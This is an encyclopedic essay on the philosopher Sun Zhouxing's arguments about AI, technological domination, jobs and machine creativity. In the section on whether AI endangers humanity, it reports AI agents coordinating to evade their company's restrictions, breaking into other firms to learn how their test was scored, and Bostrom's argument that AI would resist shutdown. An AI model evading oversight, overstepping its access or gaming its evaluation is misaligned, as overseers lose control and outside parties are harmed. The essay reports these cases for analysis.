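# Sun Zhouxing on artificial intelligence, ChatGPT and technological domination

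## Who Sun Zhouxing is and what technological domination means

Sun Zhouxing is a Chinese philosopher and translator, and one of China's leading scholars of Friedrich Nietzsche and Martin Heidegger. He is chief editor of a 30-volume Chinese edition of Heidegger and a 14-volume edition of Nietzsche. Su Manyi (2026) writes in *Thoughts from Philosophy and Art*, an interview for the business news outlet Yicai, that nobody who studies the two in Chinese can avoid the "Sun translations". Sun also works on the philosophy of technology. Since ChatGPT came out, he has argued in talks and interviews that AI will surpass humans in body and intellect, that no existing force can resist technology, and that people will need philosophy and art even more.

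In November 2020 Sun was a distinguished professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, according to Jiang Haofeng's *Technology and the Future Are a Philosophical Puzzle*, a magazine review of one of his books. By September 2022 Zhejiang University in Hangzhou listed him as a professor in its School of Philosophy, working on German philosophy, art and technology. He now heads the university's Institute of Future Philosophy. He also directs the university's library and holds its Dunhe chair, as People's Daily reported in *From Book Repository to Place of Learning* (2026).

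Outside the university, Sun and Tang Chunshan, the chairman of a biomedical incubator in Shanghai called ATLATL, opened an art space on the incubator's premises in 2018 so that artists and philosophers would work next door to biotechnology companies. They named it Benyou, Sun's Chinese translation of *Ereignis*, a central term in Heidegger's philosophy that is usually translated into English as "event" or "appropriation".

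Sun calls his overall programme "future philosophy." He holds, following Heidegger, that traditional metaphysics, the search for a permanent order behind the changing world, has ended, and that philosophers should rebuild their subject around technology, digital life and the future. *For a Planetary Thinking* (Yuk Hui, 2020) also starts from Heidegger's claim that the spread of technology over the whole planet brought philosophy to an end. If so, Hui writes, the remaining task is to reflect on philosophy's nature and future. When *Der Spiegel* asked Heidegger in 1966 what would take philosophy's place, he answered "cybernetics." Sun dates digital civilisation from 1948, when Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics* and Claude Shannon published the theory of communication that put information into binary digits.

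### Enframing and nihilism

In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), Heidegger argues that modern technology is a way in which things appear to people in the first place, as stock to order, store and call on. He accepts that the common view of technology as a set of tools is correct, but thinks it misses what matters. To the engineers of a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, the river appears as a source of water pressure. A forest appears as cellulose for the paper mill. People appear as stock too, and Heidegger points to the phrase "human resources" as a sign of this. He calls this way of seeing *Gestell*, or "enframing" in English.

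Two consequences matter for Sun. First, nobody is in charge of enframing, because the managers and engineers who order the stock are themselves part of what the system orders. Second, better machines offer no way out, since they just order stock more efficiently. But Heidegger suggests at the end of the essay that art, which is close to technology yet different from it, might offer a way out by letting things appear differently.

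Nihilism, in Nietzsche's notebooks of the 1880s, means that the highest values lose their value. He argued that Christian morality taught Europeans to prize truthfulness, which eventually led them to reject Christianity's own beliefs in God and in a truer world beyond this one. Without those beliefs, the values that rested on them lose their foundation. People may keep observing them out of habit, but the question "what for?" no longer has an answer. Heidegger later connected nihilism to technology. On his reading, when no higher values remain, all that is left is a will that organises material, and modern technology is that will at work.

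### What Sun held before ChatGPT

Sun applied this inheritance to AI more than three years before ChatGPT. In *Karl Marx's Critique of Technology and the Future Society* (2019), he reads Marx as a pioneer of the philosophy of technology and argues that Marx's critique of technology belongs together with his critique of alienated labour, meaning work whose product and purpose belong to somebody else. Sun writes that AI and biotechnology are speeding up a change in which both the human body and mind become technical, or "non-natural". He predicts that this will soon produce a new form of human being and a new kind of civilisation, which may come close to the future society Marx had in mind.

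That conclusion is surprisingly hopeful for a Heideggerian, and Sun probably reached it by thinking about labour. Marx expected communism to free people from selling their working hours in order to live, and if machines did all the work, nobody would sell their hours. Sun still drew on this idea in 2026, when he told Su that people could see the replacement of manual work as a "liberation", since writing and painting are tiring too.

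But the machines alone are not enough to create Marx's society. Marx thought their ownership mattered at least as much. If a handful of firms owned all the AI, they could end wage labour while everyone else depended on their goodwill. Sun seems to see this difficulty, because in the same 2026 interview he asks who will provide for the unemployed and how society should redistribute its wealth.

*Philosophy of the Anthropocene* (Commercial Press, November 2020) places the same change in a much longer span of time. The book grew out of lectures, which Sun finished revising only because the pandemic left him bored at home. Jiang explains that geologists divide the present period, the Quaternary, into the Pleistocene and the Holocene. The Holocene began when the last ice age ended 11,700 years ago. In 1922 the geologist Aleksei Pavlov proposed a further epoch, the Anthropocene, for the time in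 which humans shape the Earth. Sun's evidence that it has begun includes radioactive traces from bombs and nuclear waste, carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, the vast quantities of concrete, plastic and aluminium in use, and nitrogen from fertiliser.

The International Union of Geological Sciences has since declined to recognise the Anthropocene as a formal epoch, upholding a vote against it in March 2024. This does little to weaken Sun's argument, which depends only on the premise that human technology now acts on a planetary scale. The geologists who voted against the proposal did not dispute that.

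The book relies more on a comparison with money, which Sun takes from the German sociologist Georg Simmel. Gold coins stood in for goods, paper notes for gold, and online payments and virtual currencies now stand in for paper. Along the way, people came to use money to put a number on everything they value. Sun asks whether human beings will also become virtual. This updates Heidegger's worry that people will be treated as stock, with data in place of timber.

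In 2020, Sun was fairly cautious about AI itself. He discussed an essay by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who warned that AI might bring unintended results, change how people think and what they value, and reach its goals without being able to explain how. Sun replied that AI was still "weak", good at particular tasks and a long way from general human ability, but had already caused something close to panic. By 2026 he was describing AI's victory over humans in body and intellect as unavoidable.

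Sun argues in the book that if humans reach immortality through AI, that amounts to the extinction of humanity, because mortality is part of being human and whoever no longer dies is something else. Heidegger, who liked to call human beings "the mortals", would have recognised the idea. The conclusion follows largely from how Sun defines being human. Nobody has to die in this kind of extinction, which makes it very different from machines killing people. Sun uses the same vocabulary for both, so readers of his warnings have to check each time which one he means.

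### Statements since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It is a generative AI: where earlier systems translated a text or recognised a picture, Mackenzie (2023) explains in *Surprising Advances in Generative Artificial Intelligence Prompt Amazement—and Worries*, a generative system produces new text or images in reply to a request in ordinary language. Later systems do the same with sound and video. All of them learn from very large collections of examples. Three of Sun's public statements since then are:

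- Probably 2024: an interview in the series "Better, Starting from Questions", a joint production of the media company Yitiao, the milk brand Telunsu and Fudan University's School of Philosophy. Robot Global News reposted it as *Is the Future in Which AI Replaces Humans Still Far Off?* (2026), but the conversation is clearly older than the repost. The interviewer counts Sora, the video generator that OpenAI first showed in February 2024, among the new marvels, and Sun puts the year 2100 a little over 70 years away.
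- Around the end of June 2026: a lecture, "Humans and AI Technology", at the 17th Fudan philosophy conference. Sun, Li Nian and Wang Xiyuelong (2026), in *What Is AI's Last Remainder?*, summarise the part on what machines cannot digitise. Shangguan News, in *Cognitive Outsourcing in the AI Age* (2026), covers the part on people who hand their reading, writing and thinking over to machines.
- November 2026: the interview with Su, which took place at Tongji and which Yicai published on 29 November. On the day they met, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Sun also spoke there of replacing binary thinking with a ternary kind.

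These sources are interviews and short press reports of a lecture, so they give Sun's conclusions more fully than his reasons. Only the first dates from 2023–2025, so they offer little evidence of how his views developed in those years.

### Technological domination and natural humans

Sun uses the phrase *jishu tongzhi*, technological domination, to describe a condition in which technology determines how people live more than politics, religion or philosophy do. He states this most bluntly in the interview that Robot Global News reposted, where he says that "there is no longer any force that can resist technology" and that technology has become humanity's settled fate.

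Sun says in the same interview that technology now looks like a system that runs itself, and that nobody can tell who is driving it. His answer to whether it is Elon Musk, Jensen Huang or Bill Gates is "yes and no". By technological domination he does not mean a government of engineers or domination by robots. He describes AI as a system of computation and algorithms that people entered long ago through their computers and phones, and thinks they are wrong to picture it as a humanoid machine that has yet to arrive. He estimates that the phone takes up about a third of daily life. He tells children to stay off theirs and admits that he cannot control his own use.

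Sun also includes politics under technological domination. The example he gave Su was *1000 Gestalten*, a performance at the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg in which a thousand people smeared themselves with clay and walked six kilometres like zombies. Sun takes it as a protest against politics under technological domination and as a question about where the individual stands. He thinks the summit itself seemed to settle nothing.

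To show how fast this happened, Sun also says that people spent 0.01% of their time online in 1981, when he was in his second year at university, and more than 60% by 2024. Time online has clearly grown, but he names no source for these figures, and the second is hard to reconcile with his own estimate that the phone takes up a third of the day, unless other screens account for much of the difference.

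Sun calls the people who live under this domination natural humans, meaning that technology has not yet remade their bodies and minds. He credits them with the civilisation of the past 2,500 years, roughly the time since Confucius and the early Greek philosophers, and says that AI has weakened its system of values and will continue to do so. This is Nietzsche's nihilism, except that Nietzsche thought the values undermined themselves, whereas Sun thinks technology is weakening them. Sun keeps part of Nietzsche's diagnosis, saying that natural humans invented absolute truth, chiefly through philosophy and religion, and he calls this a habit of self-deception. He suspects that natural humans will not find a way out, unlike the hero of *The Truman Show*, who finds the exit from the television set where he has unknowingly lived.

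Sun thinks people will next lead a double life. Their natural powers will decline into what Nietzsche called decadence, while a "digital existence" opens up alongside the embodied one, with its own number system, logic, sense of time and idea of truth. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper. Marx hoped that people freed from forced labour would develop their powers to the full, and a humanity whose natural powers are declining does not look much like that, unless its digital existence makes up for the loss.

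The term "natural human" works better as a matter of degree. People have altered themselves with tools, writing and medicine for as long as there have been records, and Sun himself says that the phone has become an important part of the body. By that standard, hardly anyone in a modern city is still a natural human. Yet Sun told Su in 2026 that they were both natural humans, able to feel with each other and so to judge each other fairly, while neither could judge something tens of thousands of times more powerful. Gene editing is a more lasting change than carrying a phone because an edited gene passes to the next generation, and Sun says it is one of the cases he cannot make up his mind about.

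"Technological domination" is a similarly loose term, and its ambiguity matters more. Heidegger's enframing concerns how things appear to people, so no single event could refute it, since a government that bans a technology may still see its citizens as resources to be used. Sun also speaks of forces and resistance, so his claim is about history. Someone could accept everything Heidegger wrote about the Rhine and still think that parliaments, courts or strikers can stop a particular machine, but Sun's claim would be false if they often did.

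## Whether AI endangers humanity and can still be stopped

Sun begins by arguing that people already live inside AI through their phones. In the interview that Robot Global News reposted, he then warns that natural humans face a threat of annihilation and the erosion of their values. He believes that no force can resist technology any more, so he considers constant worry about it useless and cheering for it naive.

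The first step does little to support the second. Someone who spends a third of the day on a phone depends on it, and may think less clearly because of it, but this kind of dependence does not kill anybody. Such dependence is much better evidence for the claim about values, because people who get their news, opinions and company through one device will probably absorb whatever its algorithms reward. The claim about extinction needs a separate argument. Sun observes that the public worries about losing its jobs, while scholars worry that robots will wipe out natural humans, or that AI will speed up until nobody can control its dangers. He shares the scholars' worry but does not explain how the disaster would happen.

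An argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom would fill this gap. Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system far cleverer than any human could pursue almost any goal, including one incompatible with human survival. Whatever its goal, the system would be more likely to reach it if it stayed switched on and gathered resources. It could harm humans without hating them if they were in its way and it was stronger.

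In July 2026 some of OpenAI's systems behaved in a way that fits this argument. According to the office of US senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), more than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored. The agents broke into another company in pursuit of this trivial goal. A break-in is very far from extinction,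 but Sun could cite the case as support, since the agents did something that nobody in charge had chosen.

Sun relies on the authority of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who he says foresaw humanity dying at the hands of robots, with doomsday around 2100. Hawking was much less certain. In a video talk for a Beijing technology conference in April 2017, which the Chinese science outlet The Intellectual published, he said that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. He had told the BBC in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and a London audience in 2015 that computers would overtake humans within the next hundred years. Sun gives no source for the year 2100 and may have merged these two remarks. If so, Hawking's date was for machines becoming cleverer than people, not for humanity dying out.

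Sun also mentions scholars who call AI humanity's "last invention". The phrase goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, because it would make all the later ones itself. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, so he, like Hawking, left the outcome open.

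### Fate and the decision to stop

Sun also leaves open, at least in one place, whether AI can be stopped. In November 2026 he told Su that AI was bound to surpass humans in every respect "unless we decide to stop it", and called this one of his basic judgements. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier interview, in which he treats technology as humanity's settled fate. If no force can resist technology, humans cannot stop AI by deciding to.

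A change of mind is unlikely to explain the difference, because in the same conversation with Su, Sun says that AI will inevitably overtake humans in body and intellect, and that people have to accept machines replacing manual work.

The two statements fit together best if the one about fate concerns technology as a whole and the one with "unless" concerns only one line of development within it. A government could forbid the most powerful AI and still run the country through computers. Enforcing the ban would require more technology, since inspectors would have to track chips and watch every large data centre. The country's citizens would have no machine cleverer than they are, but they would live under technological domination as much as before.

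This reading resolves the contradiction in Sun's position, but if "fate" only means that people will go on living in a technical world, it leaves open whether AI will overtake or destroy them. The reading also weakens his advice about worry, because worry often gets people to stop something while they still can.

Heidegger was more careful on this point than Sun, his translator. In "The Question Concerning Technology" he calls enframing a "destining", meaning that it sends people along a certain way of seeing things, but never "a fate that compels". He thought that people who notice enframing already have some freedom towards it. Sun's phrase, *jiding mingyun*, a fate already settled, sounds much more like a fate that compels.

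Sun's own country also has a fairly clear case of a force resisting a technology. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. Sun lists gene editing among the technologies that leave people at a loss, yet the Chinese state managed to decide what to do about it. AI will be harder to stop, because hardly anyone was making money from edited babies, while companies and governments expect both money and power from AI. Stopping AI is therefore a difficult political problem, which is a weaker claim than Sun's.

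Sun's remarks about ordinary people are consistent with this. Asked in the earlier interview what people who do not make technology should do about it, he says that most of them are "melon-eaters", Chinese internet slang for onlookers. But he says everyone has a responsibility to speak about technology and to take part as a citizen in discussing its consequences, because technology no longer belongs to a few specialists. Anyone with a phone can now hear about the latest advance and react to it almost at once.

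The phone is the main way people enter the system Sun warns about, yet it also equips them to object to it. He does not seem troubled by this, and he may be right, since people who refuse to use a technology rarely know enough to criticise it well.

A duty to speak makes the most sense if speaking can change something. Sun could reply that citizens who cannot stop AI can still influence who benefits from it and how they themselves live with it. That reply is decent, but it weakens his claim from "no force can resist technology" to "no force can stop technology altogether", which few people have ever disputed. He also proposes only discussion, and does not mention votes, strikes, lawsuits or bans, the usual ways in which citizens turn an opinion into a decision.

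One reason may be that his philosophy locates resistance elsewhere, in individual creativity. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Interpreting Heidegger in China*, compare him with Zhang Xianglong, a Heidegger scholar of the same generation who drew on Confucianism and placed the family between the individual and the collective. They read both Sun's emphasis on creativity and Zhang's on filial piety as resistance to a technologised society. A person can resist in these ways, by painting or by looking after a parent, but neither will shut down a data centre. Answering whether AI can still be stopped requires knowing who is building it.

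### Who is in control

Sun answered "yes and no" to the question of whether people like Elon Musk are driving technology. Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, would simply answer "yes". In *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Chinese translation 2026), he argues against an open letter of March 2023 rather than against Sun. In that letter the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and described AI companies as locked in an "out-of-control race". Cugurullo thinks that talk of humanity losing control hides the fact that most people never had any, because a small number of powerful people and organisations hold it and make their decisions undemocratically.

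He gives two reasons for the illusion. People who do not understand how a machine works tend to credit it with a will of its own, as they did with steam engines in the nineteenth century and home computers in the 1980s. They also see the machines and the upheaval, but rarely the people who ordered them. Here he follows the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1977 that behind industrialisation there are always industrialists. On this view, people choose even the speed of change. Henry Ford made speed a principle of his factories. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia is rushing Neom, a planned region of automated cities, partly to secure his own position before his rivals can react. The United States restricts chip exports to slow AI development in China.

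If Cugurullo is right, citizens can resist AI by putting pressure on the people who control it. He gives the example of San Francisco, where protesters in 2022 stopped the police from deploying armed robots. Calling technology fate makes such protests look pointless and lets the people in charge avoid hard questions. O'Sullivan makes a similar criticism in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accusing the technology industry's "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Sun's talk of fate helps the people selling AI, although he has no such product to sell himself.

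Cugurullo goes too far when he says that AI is not getting out of control. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 are a counterexample, whether or not they had a will of their own. Managers at OpenAI chose to build the agents and run the test, so they had control in Cugurullo's sense, but they did not control what the agents did next. Having someone in charge of a project does not guarantee that its products will act as intended, and this matters more as the products become more capable.

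Competition is a harder problem for Cugurullo, as one of his own examples shows. He cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who says that Chinese technology companies have to keep innovating to survive in their market. A manager who must keep innovating to avoid bankruptcy has less control than Cugurullo suggests. Marx, on whom he draws, wrote that competition confronts each capitalist with "external coercive laws". The AI companies' promises to pause illustrate this. Anthropic undertook in 2023 to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models, and Meta and OpenAI later said that they would halt under similar conditions, but Sanders's office complains that none of them has done much to back this up. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

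"Yes and no" is therefore a better answer than it first appears, because particular people do decide, but their rivals limit their choices. A familiar way out of this kind of trap is a rule that binds all the competitors. No factory owner in Victorian England could easily have stopped employing children while others continued to, and Parliament solved the problem with the Factory Acts.

Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar want a rule of this kind for AI. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced in September 2026, has not become law. It would have the United States make the decision that Sun leaves open. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human thinking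 across a broad range of tasks, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced development would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The definition is very broad. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability in all areas. If he was right, the bill would outlaw a product people were already using. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that by November Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

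A law in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue their work. Sanders and Casar recognize this and want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Sun does not say who his "we" are, but they would have to include at least the American and Chinese governments. An agreement between them looks unlikely now. But if they fail to reach one, it will be because they distrusted each other or preferred to win, and people have sometimes overcome such obstacles, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their nuclear arsenals.

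### Jobs and the money from AI

Sun takes the public's fear of unemployment seriously, though he thinks scholars have worse things to worry about. In the earlier interview he expects the first jobs to go to be repetitive ones, such as those on an assembly line or at a till, and those that consist mainly of calculating and weighing things up, such as accounting, appraisal and programming. He says China has two or three million bank cashiers, whose jobs used to be rather enviable and who will have little to do once money is electronic. He includes his own profession, teaching. About a thousand students attended one of his courses in person over seven or eight years. When he put it online, 50,000 signed up each year, so he stopped teaching it and wonders how many teachers anyone still needs.

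He also repeats a claim that AI will take over 80% of jobs, and says he is sure this will happen but does not know when. Such figures deserve some suspicion. The same interview opens with a forecast, attributed to the consultancy McKinsey, that AI will gradually replace half of all jobs, but McKinsey's 2023 report on generative AI said that half of today's work *activities* could be automated at some point between 2030 and 2060. Most jobs consist of many activities, so someone whose work is half automated may lose the job or may do more of the remaining work.

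By 2026 Sun had become more definite. He told Su that technology bosses console people by saying that every industrial revolution created new jobs, and added, "I don't believe it". He argues that this time the replacement is total, more thorough than with steam or electricity, and that many things can now be done without people.

This argument is stronger than it may seem to anyone who has heard similar predictions fail. In the past, workers displaced by machines, such as weavers who lost their work to power looms, could eventually find new jobs because people were still better or cheaper than machines at something. If AI becomes better and cheaper at everything, that history is no reason to expect new jobs. The economist Wassily Leontief made the point with horses, which remained in use through the age of steam but were replaced by the tractor and the car. Economists usually answer that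 even a superior machine has limited time, so it makes economic sense to leave some tasks to people. That is true, but it does not guarantee that those tasks will pay enough to live on.

Everything therefore depends on whether the replacement really is total. One of the best measures of how far it has got is the benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the score of the next models in its table.

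That is a very large rise for thirteen months, and it supports Sun's view of the direction and speed of change. It fits less well with the order in which he expects jobs to be replaced. AI is learning to produce architectural drawings and animations, although this work is neither repetitive nor mainly a matter of calculation. In all the projects, the worker receives files and sends files back. This may predict which jobs are at risk better than Sun's two categories do, and it would mean that many designers are replaced before the factory workers he expects to go first.

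The index does not measure unemployment, however. A project is only part of a freelancer's job, which also includes finding clients and working out what they want. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to the client or working in a team, and the index does not cover nursing, plumbing or other work that must be done in person. It also cannot show whether cheaper designs will lead people to order more of them, or what new occupations will appear, which is what Sun and the technology bosses disagree about. A score of 100% would mean that AI could do this kind of project as well as a professional, but it would not show what the professionals would do next.

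Sun names two practical problems that follow if he is right. One is how to organise a life of leisure for everyone, and the other is who will provide for the unemployed. On the second, he says only that society must redistribute its wealth, that welfare states are already prepared, and that he believes China is preparing too.

The sociologist Sun Liping (2026) is far less confident in *Beware of Technological Utopianism*, which attacks the promises of Silicon Valley without mentioning Sun Zhouxing. The "technological fatalism" he rejects is the belief that technology will bring paradise by itself, which Sun Zhouxing does not share. But his main objection also applies to pessimistic fatalists. He argues that what happens to people depends on institutions, and that anyone who treats the future as something technology will deliver stops asking who controls the proceeds. At the moment, nearly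 all the gains go to the owners of computing power and models. The wealth that people describe as flowing to a "silicon-based" world of machines, he writes, is really flowing to the people behind them.

Sun Liping does not think redistribution alone is enough either, and he draws on the theory of the rentier state. The Iranian scholar Hossein Mahdavy introduced the term in 1970 for a country that lives mostly on rent from abroad, usually for its oil. A government with oil money does not need to tax its citizens, so it does not need to listen to them, and it gives them a comfortable life instead of political influence. Sun Liping thinks a society living on AI and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would work the same way, with automation replacing oil. The state would need neither its people's taxes nor their labour, so they would have even less bargaining power than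 citizens of the Gulf states, and the basic income would in effect buy their obedience.

Political scientists disagree about the theory itself. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and did not find that oil made them less democratic. Norway is both oil-rich and democratic, but it had a working parliament long before it found oil, which lends some support to Sun Liping's view that institutions come first. The comparison may also understate the problem in one respect, because a government that took its revenue from a handful of AI companies would probably have to listen to them.

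Sun asks how society should distribute its wealth but not how the people who receive a share could defend it, which is a serious gap in his proposal. Workers have usually won such protections by threatening to strike, and voters have won them because the state needed their taxes. Both would lose that leverage if AI replaced human labor as completely as Sun expects, so they would have to secure their share while employers and governments still need them.

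## Whether AI creates, and what it cannot take over

In the interview that Robot Global News reposted, Sun says that human artists have always worked from "small data". A painter who thinks that a few other artists have not tried something concludes that it is original. Image and video generators work from "big data", far more pictures than any painter will ever see, so Sun expects that an individual will find it extremely hard to make anything different.

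The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between an idea that is new to the person who has it and an idea that is new in human history. As Sun suggests, artists could confuse the two when they had only small data. But big data makes only the second kind of novelty harder to achieve. Someone who reaches an idea without knowing that another person had it first has still done the creative work, and loses only the belief that they were first.

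Sun adds that people need art more because it is getting harder. Difficulty alone is a poor reason, since novels without the letter e are very hard to write and few readers feel the need for more of them. Heidegger offers a better reason: if generators fill the world with variations on what people already like, works that let things appear differently become scarcer, and anyone who hopes such works offer a way out of enframing will miss them.

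The interviewer also asked about designers and artists who accuse AI of copying their styles. Sun expects their complaints to fail because they cannot find the "subject" that copied them, which he describes as truly universal. However, three American artists were able to name companies as defendants when they sued Stability AI and Midjourney in January 2023. Sun may still be right about the outcome, but for a different reason, since copyright law generally protects particular works and not styles.

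### From skill to ideas

By November 2026 Sun no longer thought people could compete with AI on manual skill. "The handwork is gone, the art is still there," he told Su. Earlier that year Pan Yunhe, a former president of Zhejiang University, had overseen an exhibition of oil paintings made with the help of AI, using a database of 600,000 pictures. Sun asked the painter Sun Yao, who was sitting in on the interview, how many pictures he had seen, ten thousand or five. Sun Zhouxing found the AI paintings immature, but he thought the imitation of brushwork was basically complete and liked how they combined the single viewpoint of Western perspective with the shifting viewpoints of Chinese painting.

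Sun concludes that painters should compete on ideas and ask whether they have one great enough to move people. He cites the American artist Joseph Kosuth, who argued in the 1960s that art is a matter of concepts. Sun still expects a revival of handwork in the next five to ten years, because people who live in a virtual world are losing the use of their hands.

Photography is an encouraging precedent for artists, but a limited one. Painters found other things to do when cameras took over recording likenesses, and painting did well in the century that followed. But AI, unlike a camera, can suggest what to paint, and Sun himself says that its creativity goes beyond what its developers put in. He points out that someone who makes a film with Sora still needs a good story, but language models write stories too. If AI is going to surpass humans in intellect, coming up with ideas is unlikely to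 remain a safe role for artists.

Sun wants to hang paintings by humans and by AI side by side without labels. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran a similar test with poetry in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers guessed the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. Most were not experts, and they may have preferred the imitations because these were easier to understand, but Sun's exhibition will probably still embarrass some painters.

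Sun Yao thinks the value of painting lies in struggling with the canvas and being drawn into it. An unlabelled exhibition cannot test this, because visitors see only the finished work.

### Move 37 and consciousness

Sun goes further and says that AI itself creates. He told Su that generation brings variation and chance, so AI is in this respect "alive" and can surprise people. In his view, AI is making art if unexpected change counts as art.

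Unexpected results alone are not enough to show creativity, since dice produce them too. Boden required a creative idea to be valuable as well as new and surprising, and Sun's best example meets her standard. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. With move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play at that stage. Sun says that all the professionals present thought it a bad move. The commentators did suspect a mistake, but Fan Hui, the European champion, soon called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four to one.

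David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues explained how AlphaGo worked in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict which move a strong player would choose. They trained a value network on games that AlphaGo had played against itself to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo explored continuations by always following the move with the highest sum Q + u. Q is the average result of the continuations already tried after that move. The bonus u is proportional to P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of continuations tried from the position, and n is the number that began with this move.

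The bonus first directs the search towards moves a human would play. As the program examines those, N grows, and so does the bonus for a move it has neglected. Eventually it tries that move too, and if the results are good, Q outweighs the bonus. The search led AlphaGo to play move 37 even though, as Silver later said, the program had put the chance of a human playing it at one in ten thousand.

Sun got the example from a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who concluded from it that one cannot deny that AI has creativity and intuition. Sun adds that the move would be inexplicable without consciousness, but the explanation above does not involve consciousness. An online discussion, *what was so great about move 37*, accepts an account of this kind as "pretty good", provided that AlphaGo could have searched that many positions during the match. Such an account would not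 teach a human player to see why the move was good, but this gap in human understanding of Go is not evidence that the program has an inner life.

Hinton thinks chatbots can have subjective experience, but he has a separate argument for it. In a lecture at MIT, *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said that people misunderstand how the term works. In his standard example, someone puts a prism in front of a chatbot's camera, and the chatbot points in the wrong direction. When told about the prism, it replies that it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton holds that it is using the words exactly as people do. One can doubt this argument, but unlike move 37, it is at least about experience.

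Sun also defines self-consciousness, saying that looking at somebody does not qualify but knowing that I am looking does. If self-consciousness means feedback on one's own behaviour, AI has it, but so does a thermostat, which heats a room, measures the result and switches itself off. Sun could require richer feedback, in which the system represents itself as the one acting. But a robot that tracks the position of its own arm does that too, and it is still unclear why being that robot should feel like anything.

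Zhang Qingxiong, in *AI's Problem of Understanding and Its Influence on Human Life*, starts from a more demanding idea, Descartes' claim that self-consciousness is self-evident. I can doubt that you are in front of me, but not that I am having the thought. Feedback gives no such certainty, since a broken sensor's readings can look the same as a working one's. People disagree about whether this certainty is essential to consciousness, but it is much closer than feedback to what Sun's example of looking at somebody brings to mind.

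His last example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead in the next round. These rules produce patterns that crawl across the grid. Conway guessed that no pattern could grow forever and offered 50 dollars to anyone who settled the question. Bill Gosper's group at MIT won the money within months with a pattern that keeps producing small moving shapes.

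Sun takes the game to show that algorithms may create life. It does show that simple rules can surprise the person who wrote them. But the same starting pattern always develops in the same way, so the game involves no chance and does not fit his claim that creation comes from chance. And hardly anyone thinks the shapes on the grid are conscious.

### Copying, reasoning and the Riemann hypothesis

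Two philosophers at Fudan University in Shanghai concede much less to AI than Sun does. Xu Yingjin (2023), in *"The They", "Bad Faith" and Chat Software*, also draws on Heidegger, who used "the they" to mean the anonymous public whose opinions people repeat without thinking. Xu argues that ChatGPT mechanises this chatter. It learns statistically, so it treats whatever most people accept as correct, and badly paid raters who have to work fast reward conventional answers. Xu writes that if ChatGPT had existed in Ptolemy's time, it would have kept marking Copernicus wrong for ever.

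In February 2023 Xu asked ChatGPT to write Brutus's last conversation with Caesar. In it, Brutus hoped that Caesar's soul would rest in heaven, which is a strange thing for a pagan Roman to say. Xu then added the motive that both men loved the same woman. ChatGPT had Brutus announce this motive and Caesar point out the contradiction, whereas a good dramatist would have let Brutus hide the motive from himself by talking about the republic. Xu expected later versions to fail as well, because the systems were trained on short passages and could not follow connections across a whole novel.

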